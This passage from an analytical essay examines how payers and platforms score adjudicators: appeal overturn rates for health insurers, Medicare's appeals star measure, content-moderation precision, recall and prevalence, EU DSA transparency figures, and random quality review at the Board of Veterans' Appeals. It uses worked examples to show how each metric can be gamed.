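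Counting everyone who makes a request, including those refused, fixes that problem, but the payer can still improve its results by having healthier members. Abaluck and colleagues warn that publishing plans' death rates might encourage this. Some evidence suggests that insurers can attract healthier people without turning anyone away. The economists Decarolis and Guglielmo found that after a 2012 reform let people join five-star plans at any time of year, these plans cut both their premiums and their benefits, which made them less attractive to people in poor health. Adjusting for how ill patients were at the start helps, but an insurer would still gain by avoiding people whose illness doesn't show up in the data.

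The adjudicator would also learn to favour outcomes that somebody records. Insurers have good data on hospital admissions but much less on pain, or on whether someone can climb the stairs at home. An adjudicator scored on admissions would score well by approving heart drugs and refusing physiotherapy, even if the physiotherapy made more difference to people's lives.

Refusing a test can make patients look healthier. If a payer counts diagnosed illnesses and its adjudicator refuses the scan that would have found a tumour, the tumour goes unrecorded until the disease becomes obvious. Deaths are much harder to hide, but many treatments that payers review, such as injections for back pain, aren't meant to prevent them.

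## Scoring by how often denials are overturned on appeal

A payer can score its adjudicator by appeals without working out how a patient would have done under a different decision. When somebody appeals, a second reviewer upholds or reverses the denial. The overturn rate is easy to calculate, many American insurers now have to publish it, and some lawmakers want to penalise insurers whose rate is too high.

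### The published rates

In 2024, Medicare Advantage insurers denied 7.7 percent of requests in full or in part, and patients or their doctors appealed 11.5 percent of those denials. According to KFF, the insurers reversed 80.7 percent of the appealed denials, at least in part. About 4.1 million denials led to about 470,000 appeals and 380,000 reversals, so insurers reversed about 9 percent of all denials.

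The 80.7 percent overturn rate covers only the denials that were appealed, so it is not the error rate for all denials. Nobody checked the 88.5 percent that went uncontested. Even if every appeal was decided correctly, the share of all denials that were wrong could be anywhere from 9 percent, if all the uncontested denials were right, to 98 percent, if they were all wrong.

The federal inspectors found that 13 percent of denied requests met Medicare's coverage rules, which suggests that the true figure is much nearer the bottom of that range. Their sample came from 2019, when patients appealed only 7.5 percent of denials and won a little over 80 percent of those appeals, so insurers reversed about 6 percent of all denials. If the inspectors' figure is right, at least half of the wrongful denials were probably never reversed.

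For 2025, KFF reports lower overturn rates of 67 percent in Medicare Advantage, 47 percent in Medicaid managed care and 43 percent in Affordable Care Act Marketplace plans. Individual insurers differ far more than these averages do. Health Care Service Corporation reversed 16 percent of appealed denials in its Marketplace plans, while Centene reversed more than 90 percent in Medicare Advantage.

KFF calculated the 2024 and 2025 figures for Medicare Advantage differently, so the fall from 81 to 67 percent doesn't mean that insurers' first decisions got better. The 2024 figure pools appeals from the whole market. The 2025 figure covers only the largest insurers, which have 69 percent of members, and leaves out urgent requests. For that figure, KFF also had to weight each insurer by its membership, because insurers didn't have to publish how many appeals they received.

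Weighting can change the result a great deal. Suppose one insurer has 3 million members and grants 40 percent of its 10,000 appeals, while another has 1 million members and grants 90 percent of its 90,000 appeals. Pooling the appeals gives an overturn rate of 85 percent, but weighting by membership gives 52.5 percent. A similar effect probably lowered the 2025 figure. In 2024, members of Kaiser Permanente, one of the largest insurers, appealed only 1.6 percent of denials and won 51 percent of those appeals, both the lowest rates of any large insurer. Because Kaiser has many members but few appeals, it counts for much more in an average weighted by membership than in one that pools appeals.

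### How a worse adjudicator can score better

Even perfectly comparable figures could rank adjudicators in the wrong order. Suppose adjudicators A and B decide the same number of similar claims, and every appeal is decided correctly. A denies 50 claims, 10 of them wrongly. Half of the people it wrongly denied appeal, as do 2 percent of the people it rightly denied. B denies 200 claims, 100 of them wrongly, and 10 percent of all the people it denies appeal.

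| | Adjudicator A | Adjudicator B |
|---|---|---|
| Denials | 50 | 200 |
| Wrongful denials | 10 | 100 |
| Appeals against wrongful denials | 5 | 10 |
| Appeals against correct denials (average) | 0.8 | 10 |
| Overturn rate | 86% | 50% |
| Wrongful denials that stand | 5 | 90 |

B wrongs ten times as many people and gets the better score. The reason is easier to see with a little algebra. Let R be the overturn rate, q the share of denials that are wrongful, and k the number of times likelier a wrongly denied person is to appeal than a correctly denied one. Then

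R / (1 − R) = k × q / (1 − q)

For A, q is 0.2 and k is 25, so the odds of an overturn are 25 × 0.25 = 6.25 and the overturn rate is 86 percent. For B, q is 0.5 and k is 1, so the overturn rate is 50 percent, the same as the share of its denials that are wrongful. A looks bad because people whose claims it correctly denied hardly ever appeal.

The same formula shows that little can be learned from the Medicare Advantage figure alone. An overturn rate of 80.7 percent means that 81 percent of denials are wrongful if k is 1, but 14 percent if k is 25.

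Counting reversals instead of calculating a rate would rank A and B correctly, with five for A and ten for B, but only if enough of B's claimants appeal. If only 4 percent did, B would have four reversals and look better than A again.

Penalties based on the overturn rate would repeat the mistake. An early draft of California's Senate Bill 363, reproduced by LegiPlex, would have penalised a health plan if more than half of the outside reviews in any one category went against it. If the appeals in the example were outside reviews in one category, A would be penalised and B, at exactly half, would not. A committee postponed its hearing on the bill in August 2025, according to CalMatters' *SB 363*. Members of Congress have also proposed penalties for insurers that lose too many appeals.

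### When appeals reveal errors

The legal economist Steven Shavell made the best case for relying on appeals in *The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction* (1995). People who lose a case often have a good idea whether the decision was mistaken. If appealing takes money or effort and reviewers can usually recognise a mistake, only people with good cases will appeal. The legal system can then correct errors cheaply, because it re-examines only the cases that probably contain one.

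Suppose a scan is worth $1,000 to a patient and an appeal takes $200 worth of time and trouble. A wrongly denied patient with an 80 percent chance of winning gains $600 on average by appealing. A correctly denied patient with a 10 percent chance would lose $100 on average, and so doesn't appeal. If patients behave this way, a high overturn rate is a sign that the appeals process is working, and A's 86 percent is no cause for concern.

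Shavell recognised that the cost of appealing might not separate the two groups neatly, and suggested that the state could adjust it with fees or subsidies. For patients, the bigger problem is that the cost varies so much from person to person. Someone who is very ill, or can't take time off work, might put the cost of an appeal at $900. That person won't appeal even with an 80 percent chance of winning. The people who don't appeal are then those who find it hardest, which fits the evidence that patients in lower-income households are among the least likely to contest a denial.

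To appeal, patients must also suspect that the insurer made a mistake. Someone refused a scan may not know what the coverage rules require, and may reasonably assume that the insurer does. Doctors are better placed to judge, but they aren't paid for the extra work.

Figures from Original Medicare show how much appeal rates differ between services. The government reviews a short list of Original Medicare services in advance, and KFF reports what happened to the denials in 2022.

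| Service | Denials appealed | Appeals won | Denials reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical equipment | 1.5% | 63.9% | 1.0% |
| Hospital outpatient services | 6.6% | 22.2% | 1.5% |
| Non-emergency ambulance trips | 19.6% | 26.3% | 5.2% |

The last column multiplies the other two. The equipment decisions look by far the worst by overturn rate but the best by the share of all denials reversed. Perhaps only people with excellent cases bothered to appeal over equipment, as Shavell's argument would predict, or perhaps many people with good cases gave up. The figures fit either explanation. Ambulance companies may appeal more because their trips here are scheduled and repeated, so one refusal can cost them a whole series of payments.

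### Late documents and early concessions

Some overturned denials were reasonable when the insurer made them. KFF notes that a high overturn rate may mean the original requests lacked documents the insurer needed. For example, a doctor's office sends a missing test result with the appeal, and the insurer then approves the treatment.

Suppose patients appeal 100 denials and win 80 of the appeals, and 50 of those wins are due to a new document. A payer could respond in two different ways.

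- It could **ask for the document before deciding**. It would then approve those 50 requests straight away, leaving 50 appeals and 30 reversals. The overturn rate would fall from 80 to 60 percent, and 50 patients would get their care sooner.
- It could **refuse to look at new documents on appeal**. Only 30 of the 100 appeals would succeed. The overturn rate would fall to 30 percent, and 50 patients who qualified for care would go without it.

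The harmful response improves the score more. Separate figures for reversals based on new evidence and those based on the original file would show the difference, but federal rules don't require insurers to publish the reasons for reversals.

Automatic outside review, which Medicare Advantage has but Medicaid managed care and Marketplace plans lack, can also raise the overturn rate. The federal health department's inspector general has suggested that the prospect of this review makes Medicare Advantage insurers review their denials more carefully on the first appeal. They would then overturn the weak ones at that stage, which would help explain their higher overturn rate.

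This explanation is plausible but incomplete. UnitedHealth reversed 81 percent of appealed denials in its Medicaid plans in 2025, even though there was no automatic outside review, while the other Medicaid insurers in KFF's comparison reversed between 22 and 48 percent. To the extent that the explanation is right, a regulator that penalised high overturn rates would discourage insurers from admitting mistakes early.

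### California's two review systems

California has two systems of independent medical review, in which outside doctors decide whether a patient needed treatment that a payer refused. One is for health plan members and the other is for people injured at work.

Their results are almost opposite. DMHC, the state's health plan regulator, reports that members got the treatment in about 73 percent of their reviews in 2024. The California Department of Industrial Relations reports in *DIR, DWC releases Independent Medical Review (IMR) report for 2025* (2026) that reviewers overturned 10.2 percent of treatment denials for injured workers in 2025, down from 12.7 percent in 2024.

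The health plan and workers' compensation figures count different things, so the difference between them doesn't show that health plans make worse decisions. The health plan figure includes everyone who ended up with the treatment, even if the plan gave in after the member asked for a review. The workers' compensation figure includes only denials that the reviewers themselves overturned. Workers' compensation reviewers also rely mainly on the state's treatment guidelines, so they have less room to disagree with an insurer that followed the same guidelines.

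The people behind the appeals also differ. In the workers' compensation system, a few doctors account for most disputes. LexisNexis' *New CWCI Study Looks at Independent Medical Review Outcomes* reports that in 2014, the top 10 percent of doctors named in decision letters accounted for 83 percent of requests for review. The study came from the California Workers' Compensation Institute (CWCI), a research body whose members are insurers and employers. CWCI's *Independent Medical Review Trends and Outcomes*, with data up to 2025, still points to doctors with many cases as a driver of disputes.

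Those disputes have continued for years, even though reviewers upheld between 88 and about 92 percent of the insurers' decisions in every year from 2014, according to CWCI's *Independent Medical Review* (2025). If people keep requesting reviews that so rarely succeed, requesting one must be very easy. Health plan members, by contrast, have to find out about the system and pursue a case themselves, so those who do probably have unusually strong cases.

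This difference alone could produce the whole gap. Suppose 10 percent of denials are wrongful in both systems, and reviewers always decide correctly. If injured workers are equally likely to contest right and wrong denials, k is 1 and the overturn rate is 10 percent. If wrongly denied health plan members are about 24 times as likely to appeal as correctly denied ones, their overturn rate is 73 percent. The two systems may well differ in the quality of their decisions, but the overturn rates can't show whether they do, because nobody knows the real values of k.

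### Medicare's rating for surviving outside review

Medicare has used appeals to score insurers for more than a decade. One measure behind its star ratings, "Reviewing Appeals Decisions", is the share of cases in which the independent reviewer upheld the Medicare Advantage plan's denial. Plans' bonuses depend on their star ratings, so the measure can affect how much money they receive.

The measure covers only appeals that a plan has already rejected once, so a plan can raise its score by granting more appeals before they reach the outside reviewer. For example, two plans might each receive 1,000 appeals, 800 of them against wrongful denials, with an outside reviewer who makes no mistakes.

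| | Plan that concedes late | Plan that concedes early |
|---|---|---|
| Appeals the plan grants itself | 700 | 790 |
| Cases sent to the outside reviewer | 300 | 210 |
| Denials the reviewer reverses | 100 | 10 |
| Score on the star measure | 67% | 95% |
| Denials reversed at either stage | 80% | 80% |

Conceding early gets 90 patients their care sooner. But both plans made the same 800 wrongful denials, and the measure doesn't account for those or for any denial that nobody appealed. Conceding early also raises the share of appeals that the plan itself grants, so a plan can do better on Medicare's measure while its own overturn rate gets worse.

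Something like this may have happened across the market. The average score rose from 88 percent in the 2015 ratings to 95 percent in the 2025 ratings, according to CMS in the Federal Register (2025). Better first decisions could have caused part of the rise. But insurers still reversed more than 80 percent of the denials that patients appealed in every year from 2019 to 2024, so they had probably already removed the cases they were likely to lose before the rest reached the outside reviewer.

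A less honest plan could raise its score by not forwarding cases it expects to lose. ACPA's *Comment on CMS 4212-P*, in which doctors who work as physician advisors urged CMS to keep the measure, lists failure to forward appeals among the common problems. A plan could also raise its score by denying more hopeless claims, which lowers the ordinary overturn rate too. If the late-conceding plan in the table denied another 300 of these claims, and the people affected pursued their appeals to the end, its score would rise from 67 to 83 percent.

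Gilat Levy analysed a related problem among judges in *Careerist Judges and the Appeals Process* (2005). In Levy's model, judges want a reputation for ability, and the people who evaluate them find out whether a ruling was right only if somebody appeals. A ruling affects the chance of an appeal, so judges partly control how much evidence about their ability comes to light. Levy found that judges can contradict earlier decisions too often, rather than playing safe to avoid reversal, because following precedent does little to prove their ability.

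An insurer has no such reason to be bold, but it can also influence which of its decisions are reviewed on appeal. The adjudicator in the worked example did this by denying people who rarely appeal. An adjudicator tuned to Medicare's measure could learn to deny freely at first and concede as soon as a capable opponent appears.

CMS is now dropping the measure, though for a different reason. Its *Contract Year 2027 Medicare Advantage and Part D Final Rule* (2026), issued in April, will remove 11 measures from the ratings because, CMS says, they concern administrative processes or no longer separate good plans from bad ones. They include "Reviewing Appeals Decisions" and a companion measure of whether plans handle appeals on time. CMS had also complained that some plans have very few cases. If the reviewer sees only 20 of a plan's denials in a year, one extra reversal lowers its score by five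 points.

CMS will drop both appeals measures from the Star Ratings, starting with the 2029 ratings. Reed Smith's *CMS makes structural changes to Star Ratings system for Medicare Advantage* lists 2027 as the review period for those ratings, so under the rule, 2026 is the last year in which a plan's appeals record can affect its stars. CMS will keep publishing the results on a separate page, according to a summary by PQA (2026), an organisation that develops quality measures for medication use.

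A court case may end the measures' influence sooner. On May 27, 2026, a federal judge ruled for the insurer Clover, which said its rating had cost it about $120 million. The judge found that CMS had exceeded its authority on ten measures, according to Groom Law Group's *Oh My Stars A Federal Court Again Upends CMS's Medicare Advantage Ratings*. The decision applied only to Clover, but CMS then recalculated every insurer's bonus rating for 2027 without either appeals measure. Becker's *CMS recalculates MA star ratings payments in wake of Clover lawsuit* reports that the recalculation could raise a plan's rating but not lower it.

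CMS appealed the ruling on July 21, according to RISE. In a memo, CMS (2026) left open how it would calculate the star ratings due that October. So the measures are still in the rules, but they have already lost their effect on one year's bonuses.

### Appeals written by AI

By 2025, patients could use free AI tools such as Fight Health Insurance and Counterforce Health to draft an appeal. If such a tool turns hours of work into minutes, many more people have time to contest a denial. In the worked example, with an 80 percent success rate, raising the chance of an appeal from 5 to 50 percent would weaken the incentive to deny by cutting the payer's average saving on a $1,000 denial from $960 to $600.

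Making appeals easier would also change the overturn rate, even if insurers decided every claim as before. Suppose half the people adjudicator A denies now appeal, whether or not the denial was right. A gets 25 appeals instead of about six and still loses five of them, so its overturn rate drops from 86 to 20 percent. If half of B's denied claimants also appeal, B's rate stays at 50 percent, but 50 of its wrongful denials are corrected instead of ten. The overturn rate now ranks the two adjudicators correctly because everyone is equally likely to appeal.

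That result depends on everybody using the tools and on reviewers not being persuaded by undeserved appeals. If AI-written letters won half of the undeserved appeals against A, its overturn rate would be 60 percent, even though its original decisions were no worse. If hospitals and confident patients adopted the tools first, insurers would have even more reason to treat them better than everyone else.

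Public figures show no clear effect of chatbots on appeal rates so far. In Medicare Advantage, 11.7 percent of denials were appealed in 2023 and 11.5 percent in 2024, the early years of widely available chatbots. The 2025 figures include overturn rates but no appeal counts, so they can't show whether the appeal rate rose that year.

If AI made weak appeals easier to write, we would expect more appeals and a lower success rate. Data on California's injured workers show a possible sign of this. Reviewers issued 114,478 decision letters in the first nine months of 2025, 8.1 percent more than a year earlier according to CWCI, and the overturn rate for the full year fell. But the rate has moved by a few points before, and the doctors who file many disputes could have caused the increase in appeals without AI.

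KFF reports that a rule CMS proposed in 2026 would make insurers publish the counts behind their percentages, including how many requests remain denied after an appeal. These counts would show whether appeals are becoming more common, but not how many of them AI wrote. Denials that nobody appeals would still go unchecked.

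## Re-checking a random sample: content moderation and veterans' appeals

In random re-review, a second reviewer decides a random sample of past cases again, which can find errors that appeals miss. It also doesn't favor any one stakeholder, because the reviewer checks only whether each decision followed the coverage rules.

### How many cases to re-check

The number of cases depends on the expected error rate, p, and the margin of error the payer will accept, m:

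n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / m²

The 1.96 means that the estimate will fall within the margin in about 95 samples out of 100. If the adjudicator gets about 5 percent of its decisions wrong and the payer wants to know the rate to within one percentage point,

n = 3.84 × 0.0475 / 0.0001 ≈ 1,825

This number hardly changes with the size of the payer, so 1,825 cases would be enough for an insurer with 100,000 requests a year or one with ten million. At an hour per case, one reviewer would need about a year to check them. Halving the margin to half a point would take four times as many cases, or about 7,300, which is still far fewer than the 62,000 patients needed to detect a half-point rise in hospital admissions.

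A simple random sample measures the error rate among denials less precisely than the rate among all requests, because it includes fewer denials. At Medicare Advantage's denial rate of 7.7 percent, 1,825 requests would include about 141 denials. If 13 percent of those were wrongful, as in the federal inspectors' sample, the margin of error would be more than five points. Reducing it to one point would take about 4,300 denials. The payer can sample denials more heavily, as long as it then weights each case to account for its chance of selection, as researchers do with the IRS's random audits.

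### How platforms score moderation

Social media companies have the most developed measures based on this kind of sampling. Removing a post that follows the platform's rules resembles a wrongful denial, and leaving up a post that breaks them resembles a wrongful approval. Unlike a wrongful approval, though, a rule-breaking post is visible to users, who can report it.

Prevalence is the share of views that go to posts that break the rules. Facebook (2019) explained that it samples views rather than posts, so a post with a million views is a million times as likely to enter the sample as a post with one view. An insurer could similarly sample dollars rather than claims, making a $20,000 implant ten times as likely to enter the sample as a $2,000 injection.

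Precision is the share of removals that were right. Meta's *Precision* (2025) says the company estimates precision by having people label a sample of removed posts. Two people may label the same post, with a third to break ties.

The table lists what each of the common measures leaves out and the behaviour it encourages.

| Measure | Errors it leaves out | What it rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | Wrongful removals | Removing anything doubtful, or showing it to fewer people |
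| Precision | Bad posts left up | Removing only the clearest cases |
| Recall: share of bad posts that the platform removes | Wrongful removals | Removing more |
| Proactive rate: share of removed posts found before any user reported them | Both | Automatic removal, and fewer user reports |
| Restorations after appeal | Bad posts left up, and wrongful removals that nobody contests | Making appeals difficult or rejecting them |
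| Contractors' accuracy: share of their decisions that an auditor agrees with | Errors on posts that contractors never see, and errors the auditor shares | Predicting what the auditor will say |

The proactive rate is the weakest of these as a score. Facebook (2021) reported that its rate for hate speech had risen from 23.6 percent to more than 97 percent, but added that the rate "doesn't tell us what we are missing". A wrongful removal also raises the rate if the software acts before any user complains. Meta's *Proactive rate* (2023) gives the example of spammers posting the same malicious link ten million times. Catching those posts would raise the rate during the attack, even if the company's detection technology hadn't improved.

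Platforms also use outside contractors to review posts, but they don't seem to publish how often auditors agree with the contractors' decisions. That agreement rate could be useful for training, but contractors who think the auditor is misreading a rule would score better by following the auditor's reading anyway.

A system can do better than another on one of these measures and worse on a different one. Suppose two systems each moderate the same 100,000 posts, of which 1,000 break the rules, and every post that stays up gets the same number of views.

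| | Cautious system | Strict system |
|---|---|---|
| Posts removed | 500 | 1,200 |
| Wrongful removals | 10 | 300 |
| Bad posts left up | 510 | 100 |
| Precision | 98% | 75% |
| Recall | 49% | 90% |
| Prevalence | 0.51% | 0.10% |

The cautious system has better precision, and the strict one has better recall and prevalence. Re-reviewing a random sample of all 100,000 decisions would estimate both kinds of error, which total about 520 for the cautious system and 400 for the strict one. The strict system is therefore better if the errors are equally bad, but the cautious one is better if wrongly removing a post is more than about 1.4 times as bad as leaving up a bad one. Someone still has to decide how bad each error is, because re-review only estimates how often each occurs.

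### Meta before and after January 2025

In January 2025, Meta began trying harder to avoid wrongful removals than missed violations. According to its *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025), the company had been removing millions of pieces of content a day in December 2024, and one or two out of every ten removals may have been mistakes. After the change, Meta kept searching for illegal content and the most serious violations, but relied more on users to report milder ones. It also switched off some error-prone automated systems and raised the confidence level others needed before removing a post. These changes moved Meta's threshold towards leaving content up, the opposite of the approach EviCore's former employees described.

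Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* (2025) reports that Facebook removed 366 million pieces of spam in the first quarter of 2025, down from 730 million in the previous quarter. It took action on 3.4 million pieces of hateful content, the fewest since 2018. Meta had also rewritten its hate speech rules to allow some posts targeting immigrants and LGBTQ people, so the new approach to enforcement did not cause all of the drop in action on hateful content.

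Meta said that it had halved its mistakes in the United States by the end of March. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) put the reduction at more than 75 percent. But a company can reduce its mistakes just by removing less, because

wrongful removals = removals × (1 − precision)

A platform that removes 100 million posts with 85 percent precision removes 15 million by mistake. If it removed only 50 million with the same precision, its mistakes would fall to 7.5 million without any improvement in its judgment. In *False Positive Volume* (2025), Meta acknowledges that the number of mistakes rises and falls with the number of removals. The digital rights group SMEX argued that Meta's numbers looked better partly because it was looking for fewer violations.

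Precision also seems to have improved. The December 2024 estimate implies precision between 80 and 90 percent. In the third quarter of 2025, it was more than 90 percent on Facebook and more than 87 percent on Instagram, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025). By the middle of 2026, it was around 91 and 92 percent, according to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026). A rise from 85 to 91 percent would cut mistakes per removal by 40 percent. The rest of a 75 percent reduction in mistakes would have to come from removing fewer posts. This comparison is rough because the 75 percent applies only to the United States and the precision figures are global.

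At first, the change increased harmful content only slightly. On Facebook, the prevalence of violent and graphic content rose from 0.06–0.07 percent of views at the end of 2024 to about 0.09 percent in early 2025. Meta attributed this partly to its work on reducing mistakes, and gave the same reason for another rise in the second quarter. Bullying and harassment increased slightly in the first quarter, and most other categories hardly changed. This supports Meta's view that many of its earlier removals had done little to protect users. But Meta measures prevalence against its current rules, so a hateful post that the new rules allow doesn't count. An insurer could similarly improve its re-review results by tightening its coverage guidelines until its old denials counted as correct.

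By the second quarter of 2026, violent and graphic content had reached 0.20–0.21 percent of Facebook views, about three times the level before the change. Meta blamed real-world events for the latest increase. Part of the longer rise may not be real, because in 2025 Meta changed how it trained the people who label its samples. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), such changes made nudity on Instagram appear to increase from 0.06–0.07 to 0.09–0.11 percent in one quarter. A payer that retrains its reviewers should therefore also have them label some old cases, to see how much of any change in the error rate comes from the training.

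Meta's error rate also depends on the denominator. Meta reported that less than 0.1 percent of everything people posted in the third quarter of 2025 was removed by mistake, which sounds much better than one removal in ten. For every 100 billion posts, 0.1 percent is 100 million. An insurer could change the denominator of the federal inspectors' finding in the same way. If 13 percent of denials are wrongful and 7.7 percent of requests are denied, only about 1 percent of all requests are wrongly denied.

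A random sample can also miss a short failure. In late 2025, a bug more than doubled Meta's wrongful removals for what the company called a very brief period. A payer that re-checks 1,825 cases a year looks at five a day, so a three-day bug would affect about 15 cases in its sample. A sudden jump in denials would reveal such a failure sooner.

### When AI does the re-checking

Prevalence is so low that estimating it takes a very large sample. If bad posts get 0.1 percent of views, a platform needs to label about 384,000 views to estimate that figure to within 0.01 percentage points. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest uses machine learning to choose the views and a language model to label them, since violations are rare and human labelling is expensive. Meta also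 said in March 2026 that it was starting to use AI to measure prevalence.

AI labelling is risky when a similar model made the original decisions. Suppose 1,000 bad posts remain on a platform because its moderation model misses a new slang term. If the labelling model misses it too, the re-check will record those posts as harmless. Meta credits language models with reducing nudity on Facebook from 0.10–0.11 percent of views in late 2025 to 0.07–0.08 percent in mid-2026. That reduction would be more convincing if people had labelled part of the sample without seeing the AI's labels. An insurer that uses one language model to decide claims and another to audit them would need the same check.

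### Error rates under the EU's Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires platforms to report the accuracy and error rate of their automated moderation. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) examines the first reports in a standard format, which cover the second half of 2025. These are some of the platforms' own figures.

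| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% |
| Instagram | 100% | 97% | 73% |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% |
| YouTube (excluding ads) | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% |

Accuracy is the share of all decisions that are correct, including decisions to leave harmless posts alone. Because most posts are harmless, a system can have high accuracy and still miss nearly every violation. If YouTube's three figures describe the same set of posts, about 10,800 of every million posts break its rules, and its software removes about 19 posts, 16 of them correctly. A system that never removed anything would have about the same accuracy, roughly 98.9 percent.

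YouTube scores higher than TikTok on accuracy, even though TikTok reports catching 94 percent of violations. YouTube's recall is so low that the company may have calculated it in an unusual way, and other parts of its moderation may catch what this software misses. Either way, the accuracy figure doesn't help judge the system. Accuracy is equally unhelpful when an insurer advertises it, since software that approved every claim in the worked example would have been 80 percent accurate.

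Platforms must also record their individual decisions in an EU database, which should match their reports. YouTube reported about 30 million removals and other actions taken on its own initiative under its terms of service, excluding ads, but the database contained only about 170,000. The rules also require error rates by language, but only four of the eight platforms gave them. In *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency*, Davy called the accuracy figures that platforms had published up to then "essentially meaningless". He also noted that experts hired by Facebook had urged it to publish precision and recall in 2019. Meta first published its global precision in December 2025.

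An overall figure can also hide a category in which a system does badly. In the first half of 2025, Facebook removed 10.9 million pieces of spam in the EU and about 680,000 posts for violence and incitement, according to Meta's *Digital Services Act Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025). Software handled more than 99 percent of the spam removals but 11 percent of the removals for violence and incitement. If precision were 98 percent for spam and 70 percent for violence and incitement, the combined figure would still be 96 percent. An insurer's overall figure could similarly hide mistakes about nursing home stays if most requests were routine, so a payer needs a separate sample for each important type of service.

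### Disputes decided outside the platforms

Users in the EU can first appeal to the platform itself. The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that platforms have reversed 30 percent of the 165 million decisions users appealed this way. Users can also go to an independent dispute body. In the first half of 2025, these bodies overturned the platforms' decisions in 52 percent of the cases they closed.

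Appeals Centre Europe, one of the dispute bodies, gives much more detail in its *Transparency Report* (2026), which covers about 10,300 decisions between April 2025 and March 2026. Where its staff could see the disputed content, they overturned the platform's decision 59 percent of the time. But in 72 percent of its decisions, the platform never sent the content, and the centre found for the user by default. Counting those defaults would raise the overturn rate to 88 percent. A random re-review therefore needs a rule for missing files, such as counting each one as an error, or a payer could protect its score by losing the records of its worst decisions.

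Unlike insurance appeals, these disputes can reveal both kinds of error, because people can also complain about posts that a platform left up. The centre overturned 52 percent of the removals it reviewed and 63 percent of the decisions to leave a post up. For drugs, weapons and other restricted goods, it reversed 65 of 100 removals but none of 19 decisions to leave a post up. For hate speech, it reversed 45 percent of removals and 70 percent of decisions to leave posts up. Platforms may therefore be too strict about restricted goods and too lenient about hate speech, which a single error rate wouldn't show.

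These cases are not a random sample, though. Three campaign groups brought more than 1,000 of the disputes about posts left up, and they had good reason to choose strong cases. The centre also overturned 55 percent of the Facebook removals it reviewed, while Meta puts Facebook's precision at about 91 percent. By the formula for overturn rates, both figures could be right if people whose posts Facebook wrongly removed were about 12 times as likely to reach the centre as people whose posts it rightly removed. Testing the 91 percent figure would require a random sample labelled by someone outside Meta.

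The centre's decisions aren't binding, so winning a dispute may not change anything. After more than 1,000 decisions on the campaign groups' cases, the centre knew of only a handful that platforms had carried out.

### Random review at the Board of Veterans' Appeals

The best test of whether re-checking improves decisions comes from the US Board of Veterans' Appeals. Its judges hear appeals from veterans denied disability or other benefits. A veteran who loses there can appeal to a federal court, which may reverse the decision or remand the case, sending it back for the Board to decide again.

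The Board began scoring its own accuracy in the 1998 fiscal year. For nearly 15 years, it picked 5 to 10 percent of its judges' draft decisions at random, and a team of full-time lawyers checked them before the Board issued them. When they found a legal error, they wrote the judge a memo so the judge could correct it. The programme was supposed to measure accuracy and reduce the number of cases that came back from the court.

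Because the Board chose the drafts at random, the cases that the lawyers checked should have differed from the rest only in being checked. *Quality Review of Mass Adjudication* (Ho, Handan-Nader and colleagues, 2019) compared the two groups using the Board's records of nearly 600,000 cases. If the reviewers were catching the errors that mattered to the court, the court should have sent checked cases back less often. The researchers found that the checks had no appreciable effect on how often veterans appealed or how often the court overturned or remanded the decisions. With so many cases, they would almost certainly have detected a large benefit.

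*When the VA misrepresents performance, veterans suffer*, from Stanford's economic policy institute (SIEPR), notes that the Board claimed 94 percent accuracy for 2018, when its output rose 62 percent, from 52,661 decisions to 85,288. Yet the court sent back or reversed most of the decisions that veterans challenged.

The court's remand rate doesn't by itself prove the accuracy score wrong, because veterans and their lawyers choose which cases to appeal. A remand also doesn't always mean the veteran deserved the money. The court often sends a case back because the judge didn't explain the decision well enough.

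The random comparison is much stronger evidence, because selective appeals would affect both groups equally. Suppose the court would normally send back 70 of every 1,000 decisions. If the reviewers flagged 60 of 1,000 drafts, and those were mostly the cases heading for a remand, correcting them would have prevented most of the 70. Remands didn't clearly fall, which suggests that the reviewers and the court disagreed about what counted as an error, or that the memos didn't fix the problems they identified.

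Ho and colleagues concluded that the programme was probably ineffective by design, because the Board wanted a high accuracy score and this conflicted with correcting errors. Every error the reviewers recorded lowered the score, so defining errors narrowly raised it and left more mistakes in place. David Ames, one of the researchers, who had worked at the Board, said in Medical Xpress' *New research finds flaws in veterans' claims system* (2019) that the Board's talented lawyers had been producing "an essentially arbitrary number that glossed over quality problems".

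GAO had already reported problems in 2002 with how the Board selected decisions for review and calculated its accuracy rate, according to its *VA Disability Benefits* (2005). In a later review, GAO described a monthly random check for errors that the Board itself defines, and found that the Board hadn't fully investigated the causes of common errors. *Due Process and Mass Adjudication*, a companion to the 2019 study, examined quality checks in three federal agencies and found deep confusion about their purpose.

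The study shows that drawing cases at random isn't enough to make a review useful. Re-review might still work for a payer, though, because a payer could avoid the conditions the Board's reviewers worked under.

### Who should decide the cases again

The second reviewers shouldn't know the first decision. The Board's lawyers read a judge's finished draft, and accepting a reasonable argument is easier than working out the answer independently. Meta's precision samples contain only removed posts, so anyone who knows the sample's purpose also knows that Meta removed each post. A payer could mix approved and denied requests and remove the decision letters. It should also give the second reviewers the same documents the adjudicator had, since later evidence could make a reasonable denial look careless.

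The payer could easily test whether second reviewers defer to the first decision by showing it to half of them, chosen at random, and hiding it from the others. If the reviewers who saw it agreed with it 97 percent of the time and the others 90 percent, seven percentage points of the apparent accuracy would come from deference.

The reviewers also should not report to the manager whose adjudicator they are scoring. The Board and Meta both measure themselves and can present the results as a success. CMS's planned audits of WISeR vendors are more independent, though the results have little effect on the vendors' pay. An outside body should also choose the sample, after the decisions are final. If the payer knew in advance which cases the reviewers would see, it could take special care with only those.

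Finally, the reviewers need a written standard, or they will disagree with the adjudicator even when it is right. If the adjudicator and a reviewer are each wrong in 5 percent of cases, and their mistakes are independent, they will disagree about 9.5 percent of the time, so the adjudicator's error rate will look almost twice as high as it is. With two reviewers per case and a third to break ties, the disagreement rate drops to about 5.7 percent, as long as the reviewers' mistakes are also independent of each other.

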